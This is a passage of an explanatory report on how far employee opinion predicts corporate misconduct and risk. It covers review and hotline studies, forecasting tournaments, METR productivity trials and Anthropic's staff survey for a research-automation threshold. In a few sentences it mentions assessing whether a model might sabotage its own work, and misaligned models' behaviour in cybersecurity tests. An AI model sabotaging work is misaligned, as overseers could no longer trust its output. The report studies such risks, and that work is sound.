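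Such comparisons can show that the companies whose employees sound most worried get into trouble more often than the rest, which means staff opinion can be used to rank organisations by risk. It is much harder to show that staff opinion gives a calibrated probability for any one company, such as a 10% chance of a fine next year. A ranking helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors first, but the regulator needs a probability to decide whether a danger justifies stopping a launch. Nearly all the evidence from other industries is about rankings.

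### Employee reviews and later violations

Glassdoor is a website where current and former employees anonymously rate and describe their employers. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, tested whether the wording of these reviews predicts corporate misconduct. They used reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. They measured misconduct using Violation Tracker, a database maintained by the non-profit Good Jobs First, and counted 67 kinds of violation, from accounting fraud to breaches of workplace safety rules.

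Campbell and Shang looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the rules than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined the word counts into risk scores and tested the scores on companies they had not used to build them. The next table, from the study's *Online Appendix 5*, shows the model's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranked a violator above a non-violator.

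| Outcome | Without the review text | With the review text |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in several years | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Highly visible violations in several years | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Criminal violations | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The model without the text already included each company's past violations, size, industry, finances, press coverage and overall Glassdoor rating. Adding the text put only about 17 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order for repeated violations, and the gain for criminal violations could easily be due to chance. But the test measures only what the text adds to the other data. The text was most useful for predicting long-term risk at companies with little history of violations, a group that includes most AI companies.

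The study also suggests that general questions can miss misconduct that staff know about. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened two million fake accounts to meet sales targets. One employee had written on Glassdoor in 2012 that "everyone lies about their numbers", and others had mentioned sales goals that were hard to reach. Yet all the reviewers whom Campbell and Shang quote gave the bank's culture four or five stars out of five. A researcher who had asked them whether the bank was ethical might well have concluded that nothing was wrong. Asking AI company staff what happens when a test threatens a launch date may therefore be more useful than asking whether their company is responsible.

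The main weakness is that the database contains only violations that the authorities caught. An employee who complains on Glassdoor about unpaid overtime may also complain to the Labor Department, so the same grievance can lead to both the review and the fine. Employers can also manipulate their Glassdoor ratings, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted by Ask The Headhunter, a careers blog.

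Even when a model ranks companies well by risk, the probability that any one of them will commit a crime can be low. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 companies will commit a crime, and that a model ranks a criminal company above an innocent one 80.7% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 companies with the highest scores will include about five of the ten criminals. An inspector who visited 100 companies at random would find only one on average, so the ranking helps a lot. But about 95 of the 100 highest-scoring companies are innocent, so a high score is far from proof of a crime. The inspector can work out that only 5% of these companies are criminal because somebody has recorded what happened at many companies with similar scores.

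Star ratings also contain some information about misconduct. Yuqing Zhou and Christos Makridis compared Glassdoor ratings with financial misconduct between 2008 and 2016 in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Ratings were 0.20 standard deviations lower in years when misconduct was under way, mainly among older staff, people who were probably managers and those in the headquarters' state. If individual ratings follow a bell curve, a review written during misconduct would be lower than one written at another time only about 56% of the time. Ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations after the public learned of the misconduct. A low rating is therefore more likely to reflect misconduct that is already public than misconduct that is still hidden.

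### Employees' views of their company's prospects

Employees have also predicted how well their company will do, which tests whether they have useful inside knowledge without asking them to accuse anyone. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) used Glassdoor reviewers' predictions of their company's business outlook over the next six months. The average prediction helped forecast the company's later operating performance. It also predicted share returns at companies that few analysts and investors follow, which suggests that employees had information that share prices did not yet reflect.

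Two of the results matter for surveys of AI company staff. Employees' predictions were more informative when they came from a larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable group, as one would expect if colleagues who work closely together make the same mistakes. The predictions also predicted bad news more strongly than good news. Regulators would mostly ask AI company staff about bad news, but employees have much more reason to hide a skipped safety test than weak sales.

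Hales, Moon and Swenson (2018) reached a similar conclusion from 158,352 reviews of 1,265 large American companies, an average of about 125 per company. They found that staff opinion helped predict income growth, restructuring charges and earnings surprises.

An average outlook isn't a probability, however. If every employee thinks there is a 60% chance that business will improve, they may all choose the positive answer. The survey would then show 100% optimism about something that fails to happen 40% of the time. The same survey could still rank companies well if fewer people choose the positive answer at companies with worse prospects. (Google's internal prediction markets did produce probabilities, though optimistic ones.)

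### Why more hotline reports can be a good sign

Most large companies have a hotline or website where staff can report misconduct internally. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million such reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. According to slides by Welch (2021), staff filed them between 2004 and 2017 on subjects including accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft.

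Stubben and Welch found that companies whose hotlines received more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of their study, which covered more than 900 companies. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year, and their total settlements were 8.9% lower. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements. These differences are modest. For a company that would otherwise have 50 pending lawsuits, 3.9% is about two.

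This may be because the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to speak up as well as on how much goes wrong. If one company has 50 problems and staff report 60% of them, it receives 30 reports. If another has 100 problems and staff report 20%, it receives 20. The second company has twice as many problems but looks better, and its managers learn about a much smaller share of them before they reach court.

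Stubben and Welch could not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Profitable companies and those with stronger governance used their systems more, so the heavy users might have had fewer lawsuits anyway. Stubben and Welch also measured use in several ways, not just by counting reports. Still, the result is strong enough that a regulator should not assume an AI company with 40 internal reports is more dangerous than one with four. It would help to know how many employees had seen a problem and kept quiet, which a protected survey could estimate.

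### Safety surveys and injuries

Companies in dangerous industries often survey workers about safety climate, meaning how workers see the organisation's safety policies and practices. A typical question is whether managers would delay a job to make it safer. Researchers can compare the answers with injury records, and a regulator would want to ask AI company staff similar questions.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. Of the factors it examined, a work group's shared view of safety had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. But many studies in this field surveyed workers about safety after the injuries had happened. A worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably think less of the company's safety practices, but that doesn't show she could have predicted the accident.

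*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated the two directions. In the table, a negative correlation means that better opinions go with fewer injuries.

| What the studies compared | Results combined | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past injuries with a group's later opinion | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| A group's opinion with later injuries | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 |
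| Past injuries with an individual's later opinion | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 |

Injuries predicted a group's opinion slightly better than its opinion predicted injuries, but the margins of error overlap so much that the reverse could easily be true. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke did find the reverse, with opinion correlating at −0.22 with past injuries and −0.33 with later ones, but it mixed individuals with groups. The evidence suggests that both effects are real but doesn't show which is larger.

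A correlation of −0.24 is weak. If opinions and injuries both followed bell curves, the group with the worse opinion would later have more injuries in about 58% of pairs of groups, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also varied between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between −0.65 and 0.18 in most settings, so in some workplaces staff opinion may not predict injuries at all. Staff opinion also predicted injuries less well over longer periods.

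Answers to questions about whether managers were committed to safety correlated more consistently with later injuries, at −0.30 with a range of −0.41 to −0.18. This is encouraging for surveys of AI company staff, because a researcher could ask similar questions about managers' commitment to testing.

Questions about how dangerous the job is inflated the link between past injuries and opinion, because people in dangerous jobs, such as firefighters, get hurt more often even if their managers are very careful. A researcher who asks AI company staff whether their work is dangerous could make the same mistake. An employee might say yes because the company's models are powerful, even if she thinks the company tests them properly.

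Injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit that suggested workers did not report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they feared discipline. If workers who distrust their managers report fewer injuries, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are, and staff opinion will seem to predict injuries less well than it does.

### What a substantiated report proves

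Surveys measure the opinions of whole groups. For individual accusations, the closest measure of accuracy is the substantiation rate, the share of reports that investigators confirm.

NAVEX, which sells hotline software, published the *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), covering 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation wholly or partly confirmed 44% of the reports on which it reached a decision. The middle 80% of organisations ranged from 8% to 83%, which probably reflects how they handle reports more than how truthful their employees are.

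| Type of report | Share substantiated, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

An AI company that receives a report of an unsafe product could use the 69% only as a rough starting point, because the reports behind that figure could be about something as simple as a broken machine, which an investigator can inspect. A claim that managers ignored a model's hidden fault is much harder to check. The rates also change from year to year. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in one year, and employees probably did not become that much worse at spotting accounting problems in that time.

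NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that an investigation proves inaccurate, but many reports closed as unsubstantiated don't meet that definition. An employee who correctly reports that her manager demoted her for complaining may still have her case closed as unsubstantiated, because motives are hard to prove. In most of these cases the company is also investigating itself, and it may face a lawsuit if it confirms the report.

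Most reports can therefore be true even when the substantiation rate is low. If 80 out of 100 reports are true, and investigators can prove half of the true ones and never confirm a false one, they will substantiate 40 reports and reject 60. Two-thirds of the rejected reports (40 out of 60) will be true. If investigators could prove every true report, the substantiation rate would rise from 40% to 80%, even though the employees' reports were no more accurate.

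NAVEX also leaves out reports that organisations close for lack of information. If an organisation receives 100 reports, confirms 22, rejects 28 and closes the other 50 for lack of information, its rate is 44% rather than 22%. A company could therefore raise its rate by closing doubtful cases this way instead of rejecting them.

Organisations confirmed a median of 50% of reports from people who gave their names but only 34% of anonymous ones. Some anonymous reporters may be careless or malicious, but part of the gap must arise because investigators can easily question a named employee further, whereas people who reported anonymously returned to the reporting system in only 31% of cases. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an anonymous report from an AI company is only two-thirds as credible as a named one.

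Substantiation rates don't measure calibration either, because companies don't usually ask people who report to hotlines how sure they are. An employee who reports a suspicion she thinks is 30% likely to be right may be doing what the company wants. If she makes ten such reports and investigators confirm three, her estimates were accurate, but her record will look worse than that of a colleague who reports only what he has seen himself. An AI company could fix this easily by asking about confidence on its reporting form and keeping the answers, provided it also told staff that uncertain reports would not count against them.

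### Why these results are harder to use at AI companies

These studies give some reason to expect that AI company staff could help a regulator rank companies, but they relied on far more organisations than the AI industry has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, a researcher needs about 134 independent organisations. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, which make 36 pairs. A survey that ordered 58% of those pairs correctly would get about 21 right and 15 wrong, so it could easily rank a careful company below a reckless one.

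Severe harms are also too rare to show whether probability estimates are accurate. If each of nine companies independently had a 5% chance per year of a given kind of disaster, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them had one in three years. Beus and colleagues note the same problem with injuries. A workplace that has had none may be safe, or there may not have been enough time for one to happen.

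Past violations were among the best predictors in Campbell and Shang's study, but AI companies have also had little time to build up a record of them, and California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. The study's word scores come mostly from other kinds of company. The word "Saturday" helped to predict violations, perhaps because staff used it when managers pushed them to work at weekends. At an AI start-up, where many people work at weekends because they want to, it may mean very little. Employees' opinions may go out of date faster, since a company can replace its models, its safety policy and half its safety team within a year.

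A researcher could avoid some of these problems by comparing teams instead of companies. Many of the groups in the safety climate studies were teams or sites within a larger organisation. If an AI company had 60 teams that run or depend on safety tests, the researcher could ask each team every quarter how likely the next required test is to finish on time. A year of this would produce 240 answers to compare with the company's records, though answers from the same team would not be fully independent. If only 50% of the tests that teams rated 70% likely to finish on time did so, the researcher could correct later answers accordingly. The board would then have usable probabilities for late tests, but would still not know how much a late test adds to the chance of a disaster.

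## How well AI experts and AI company staff have forecast and estimated

Several studies have checked the predictions and estimates of people who work with AI against what happened. Most of the questions were about the technology or people's own productivity, and almost none were about how a company behaves. The results still matter to a board member deciding how far to trust an engineer's figures, particularly since Anthropic has begun to use staff opinion as evidence when it decides how dangerous a model is.

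### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP surveys, brought together 169 people to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, who had proven records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

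Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, who are good general forecasters without that specialist knowledge. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

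Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
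| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts may have forecast AI progress better because they were more enthusiastic, rather than better informed. Both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in a technology seem to expect it to advance faster than other people do, which improves their scores only when it does. The four AI outcomes also all resulted from the rapid improvement of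 language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

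Anyone who scores AI company staff should include a similar rule, such as predicting that the company will do whatever it did last time. Suppose a company published a safety report on launch day for nine of its last ten models. An employee who gives a 90% chance for the next one may be perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't shown any inside knowledge. She would have shown it if she had given a 30% chance before the one launch where the report came late.

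The Institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The short-run scores therefore give no reason to prefer the estimates of the worried or the unworried, though some long-run estimates may still be better than others. The same could be true inside an AI company. If a board used Cooke's method to choose whose estimate of a disaster to trust, it would be assuming a link that the Institute did not find in this tournament.

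### LEAP's industry members

The question about 2030 scenarios that the Institute at first misreported came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The broad label "industry professional" does not alone show how many of the 57 work for the companies whose conduct is at issue here.

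The Institute's summaries of two later waves combine industry members and academics into one set of figures for all experts, which they compare with figures for superforecasters and the public. No accuracy scores for each group of experts seem to have appeared in 2026 either. When scores do appear, the size of the groups will limit what they can show. If 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists answer a yes-or-no question, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points could be chance.

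In the early results available, the experts as a whole again underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

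The experts were wrong by three problems, which is a clear miss but less dramatic than an error of four years suggests. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the set had only 15 problems. When the Institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one. The experts were in effect predicting that a model would soon solve two, and it solved five.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours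 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

In the same survey, superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. This reversed the pattern in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters had been the more cautious group on AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by about twice as much as experts did.

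Forecasts of capabilities can indirectly affect judgements of conduct. The employee who estimated a 1.8% chance of harm assumed a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. If staff tend to underestimate what their models can do, both figures may be too low, even if she is right about the shortened test.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge work they have just done, as well as future events. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

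| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Allowing for the margin of error, AI made the tasks take between 2% and 39% longer. The developers' estimates were closer than the outside experts', but they too wrongly thought AI would shorten the tasks, and their average estimate changed by only four percentage points after they finished the work.

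They probably learned so little because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours has to guess how long it would have taken without AI, and she never finds out whether she guessed right. The averages also show only that the developers were biased as a group, not whether those who felt AI helped them most were in fact helped most, which would be a kind of discrimination.

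In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In the raw results (METR, 2026), tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both margins of error include zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing tasks and people are probably those AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger than the measured one. The first trial is therefore good evidence that experienced people can misjudge their own work, but it doesn't show how much AI company staff exaggerate today.

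### Reported and measured gains at AI companies

In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

METR (2026) gives an example of why the two can differ. With AI, a researcher can quickly build an interactive display of her data that would otherwise have taken much longer, but the display may not matter much to her project. At Anthropic, 27% of the work staff did with Claude in 2025 consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Counting all the time AI saved on such tasks would exaggerate its benefit.

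Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well. METR slightly favours the first explanation. If it is right, telling people about past errors could be an easy way to improve their estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, though, so the figures may not represent technical workers.

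Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says that this fits the impressions of 130 employees polled in March. But Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If employees feel productive because they see a lot of code appearing, the poll and the line count will agree even if both are too high.

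Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by the fourfold productivity gain in its Mythos Preview system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. On a straightforward reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour without it. That is a far stronger claim than that employees finish many of their tasks four times faster.

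Working from outside OpenAI, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much engineering effort went into contributions to the public code of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The share of contributors' working days estimated to represent at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch says this is not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI. As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is still the only study that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same people.

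### Staff opinion in place of a safety test

Anthropic nevertheless came to depend on staff opinion for an important safety decision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of managing risk would stop working. Anthropic used to rule out this capability mainly with automated tests, but by late 2025 its models were passing most of them, so it asked its staff whether they thought a model had reached the threshold.

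| | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 18 | 16 |
| Who they were | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool | A deliberately wider mix of technical staff |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more than 50% likely that it could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? |
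| Rule set beforehand for ruling the threshold out | Fewer than half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below three times | None |
| First answers | Nobody thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Published result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Reported productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

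The rule for Opus 4.5 was lenient. Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold even if eight of the 18 respondents had said that the model fully replaced a junior researcher, though the actual answers were well within this part of the rule. The choice of the median also mattered. The median gain of 100% means twice the output, which is below the limit of three times, but the mean gain of 220% means 3.2 times. Anthropic described both the survey and its thresholds as new and likely to change.

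For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "rests primarily" on the survey. Five of the 16 respondents did not give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their first answer to this question, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. It concluded that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement.

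Anthropic did not treat the result as conclusive. It said the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and it published the report that crossing the threshold would have required, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. When Anthropic surveyed staff again for Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought that the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

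### How METR judged the survey

Anthropic also relied on the Opus 4.6 survey when it argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

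METR's most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have published the same "0 of 16". A 40% chance of crossing a major danger threshold within three months is not reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage. Percentages would also make it possible to calculate Brier scores later.

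The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Staff could see from the title that the survey was about "ASL 4", the level of safeguards associated with the threshold, and the opening lines described the survey as one of the main inputs to the ASL 4 decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers these minor problems.

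Contacting only the five who gave worrying answers is also risky, because people who misread the question can err in either direction. Suppose that four of the 16 would say yes on careful reflection, but two of them misread the question and say no, while three of the other 12 misread it and say yes. The first count is five, as it was at Anthropic. If the company talks only to those five, three change their answers and the count falls to two, whereas talking to all 16 gives the correct count of four.

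METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed reporting instead that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

Even a clean "0 of 16" would be weak evidence about the rest of the company. If the 16 had been a random sample, it could plausibly have included no one with the opposite view even if up to about 17% of technical staff held it. METR also doubted that people could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools, and cited its 2025 trial as a reason to question whether staff are calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

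METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Opus 4.6 had also been public for months without credible reports that it had automated research in any dangerous field. On that evidence, the 11 people who first said "unlikely" were probably right. But the question was only about what *could* be built in three months, so the fact that nobody seems to have built it doesn't quite prove them right.

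The review was less independent than an ordinary audit. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not, and it made no redactions.

### Incentives and group pressure

When benchmarks stopped being useful, Anthropic replaced them with the opinions of employees who own its shares and work with the team that built the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in this. An employee who answers "already possible" may expect to delay a launch, annoy colleagues and have to explain the answer. The five who gave such answers did have to explain them, and employees who read the system card now know that this can happen.

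None of this proves that pressure changed the answers. Anthropic gave METR only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but METR saw no reason to think the company had pushed people hard. Saying yes may also have had smaller consequences than it seemed, since Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Some incentives also work in the other direction. Staff may be proud of the model and exaggerate what it can do, and those who have reorganized their work around it may be reluctant to admit that it saves them little time.

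The company could measure the effect of pressure by randomly giving half of its respondents an anonymous form and asking the other half for their names. If many more people say yes anonymously, the others are probably afraid to. With eight people in each half, the company could detect only a very large difference, but with the 130 people who answered the March poll, it could detect a gap of about 17 percentage points. METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about gains across the company, since they may give more grounded answers than people judging their own work. Managers may know more about a team's output, but they also have more to lose if a launch is late.

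By August, Anthropic was using a different threshold, a pace of AI progress twice what it was before AI sped it up. SiliconANGLE reports that the company judged that progress had not reached this pace, but was less confident than before. In September, Anthropic cited outside testing by METR to support its own assessment of new models. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

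### Facts and imagined alternatives

People in these studies often made mistakes when they had to estimate something they couldn't observe, such as how long a task would have taken without AI. But an employee asked whether a safety test ran for three days or three weeks can remember the answer or look it up. The METR trial therefore gives little reason to distrust what staff report about such facts, although they may still lie or misremember.

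But many judgements of conduct depend on an imagined alternative, even when the question sounds factual. Saying that managers *rushed* a test means that it would have lasted longer without the launch date, and saying that they *ignored* a warning often means that they would have acted differently if they had taken it seriously. An employee may be as confident about such claims as the developers were about their speed, and just as unlikely to find out that she is wrong. Nobody has tested whether people make similar errors about conduct, but the two kinds of judgement are similar enough for a board to ask what an employee saw before asking what she thinks caused it.

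The Opus 4.6 survey raises both kinds of question. The messages could settle the factual question of whether all 16 people ended up putting the chance below 50%, and the person who never directly answered might have noticed that the published result was wrong. It is much harder to know, perhaps even for the other four themselves, whether they would have changed their minds if nobody from the company had contacted them.

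An AI company could measure how much worse its staff are at the second kind of question. Before an audit, it could ask them how many days each recent safety test lasted, and how many days it would have lasted without a launch date. The auditor could check the first answers against the test logs. To check the second answers, the company would need to randomly choose which of some tests had a deadline, much as METR randomly chose which tasks the developers in its study could do with AI. The company should do this only with practice tests or repeats of completed tests, so that it doesn't release a model with too little testing.

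## Whether accuracy holds across groups of staff and kinds of judgement

There don't seem to be any scores that show which groups of AI company staff have usually judged correctly, or whether people who are reliable about facts are also reliable about risks. So a board member who hears from a safety researcher that managers rushed a test, and from a product engineer that nobody did, has to start from what each group can see and what it stands to gain.

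### What each group sees and wants

Safety staff usually know most about how a test went and who raised concerns. But they may not know that product engineers fixed a fault it found a week later, in which case they will judge the company too harshly. A safety team also tends to get more money and attention when managers think the dangers are large. But the same team often designed the test and may be reluctant to admit that it was poor. Product staff are more likely to be too lenient, because their careers depend on launches and they may never hear the safety team's warnings. Those who wanted more time to fix bugs could instead be too harsh and see any firm launch date as reckless.

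Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but what they know goes out of date. They may condemn a practice the company has since dropped, or defend one that has got worse since they left. Many still own shares or want a good reference, while others have joined a rival or a campaign group that would welcome a damaging story. Current employees can check recent events, but fear for their jobs and equity will make many too kind to the company, though someone losing an argument with her manager may exaggerate its faults.

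New employees remember how their last employer did things, so they may notice habits that their colleagues no longer find odd. They can also misread what they see, for instance by assuming nobody runs a test when another team runs it later. In Google's internal prediction markets, new employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. Long-serving staff know which promises the company has kept and how many earlier alarms proved false, but they may also have grown used to risks that haven't yet hurt anyone.

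Engineers see faults up close, but they may overrate a fault they have spent months on, or underrate it because they are proud of the design. Managers hear from several teams, so they may know about a safeguard that an engineer doesn't. But people often soften bad news before passing it to managers, and a manager who approved the schedule has a reason to believe the softened version. A new manager might exaggerate the problems she inherited.

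### Engineers and managers on the Space Shuttle

A well-known comparison of engineers' and managers' risk estimates comes from NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

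NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' figure is in some doubt. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of Shuttle operations, later said the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. It also reports that a contractor's study just after the accident gave 1 in 78. The table shows how likely two or more losses would have been if each estimate had been correct for every flight.

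| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA before Challenger, according to O'Connor | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Contractor's study after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 52% |

Both versions of the managers' figure were almost certainly far too low. The engineers' figure is harder to assess, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

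The risk also changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of earlier ones. The risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights, the last of which was Challenger's. It then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents, by almost a factor of ten overall. Orr (2015) reports the study's estimates as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. A press report quoted on the website collectSPACE gives somewhat higher early risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

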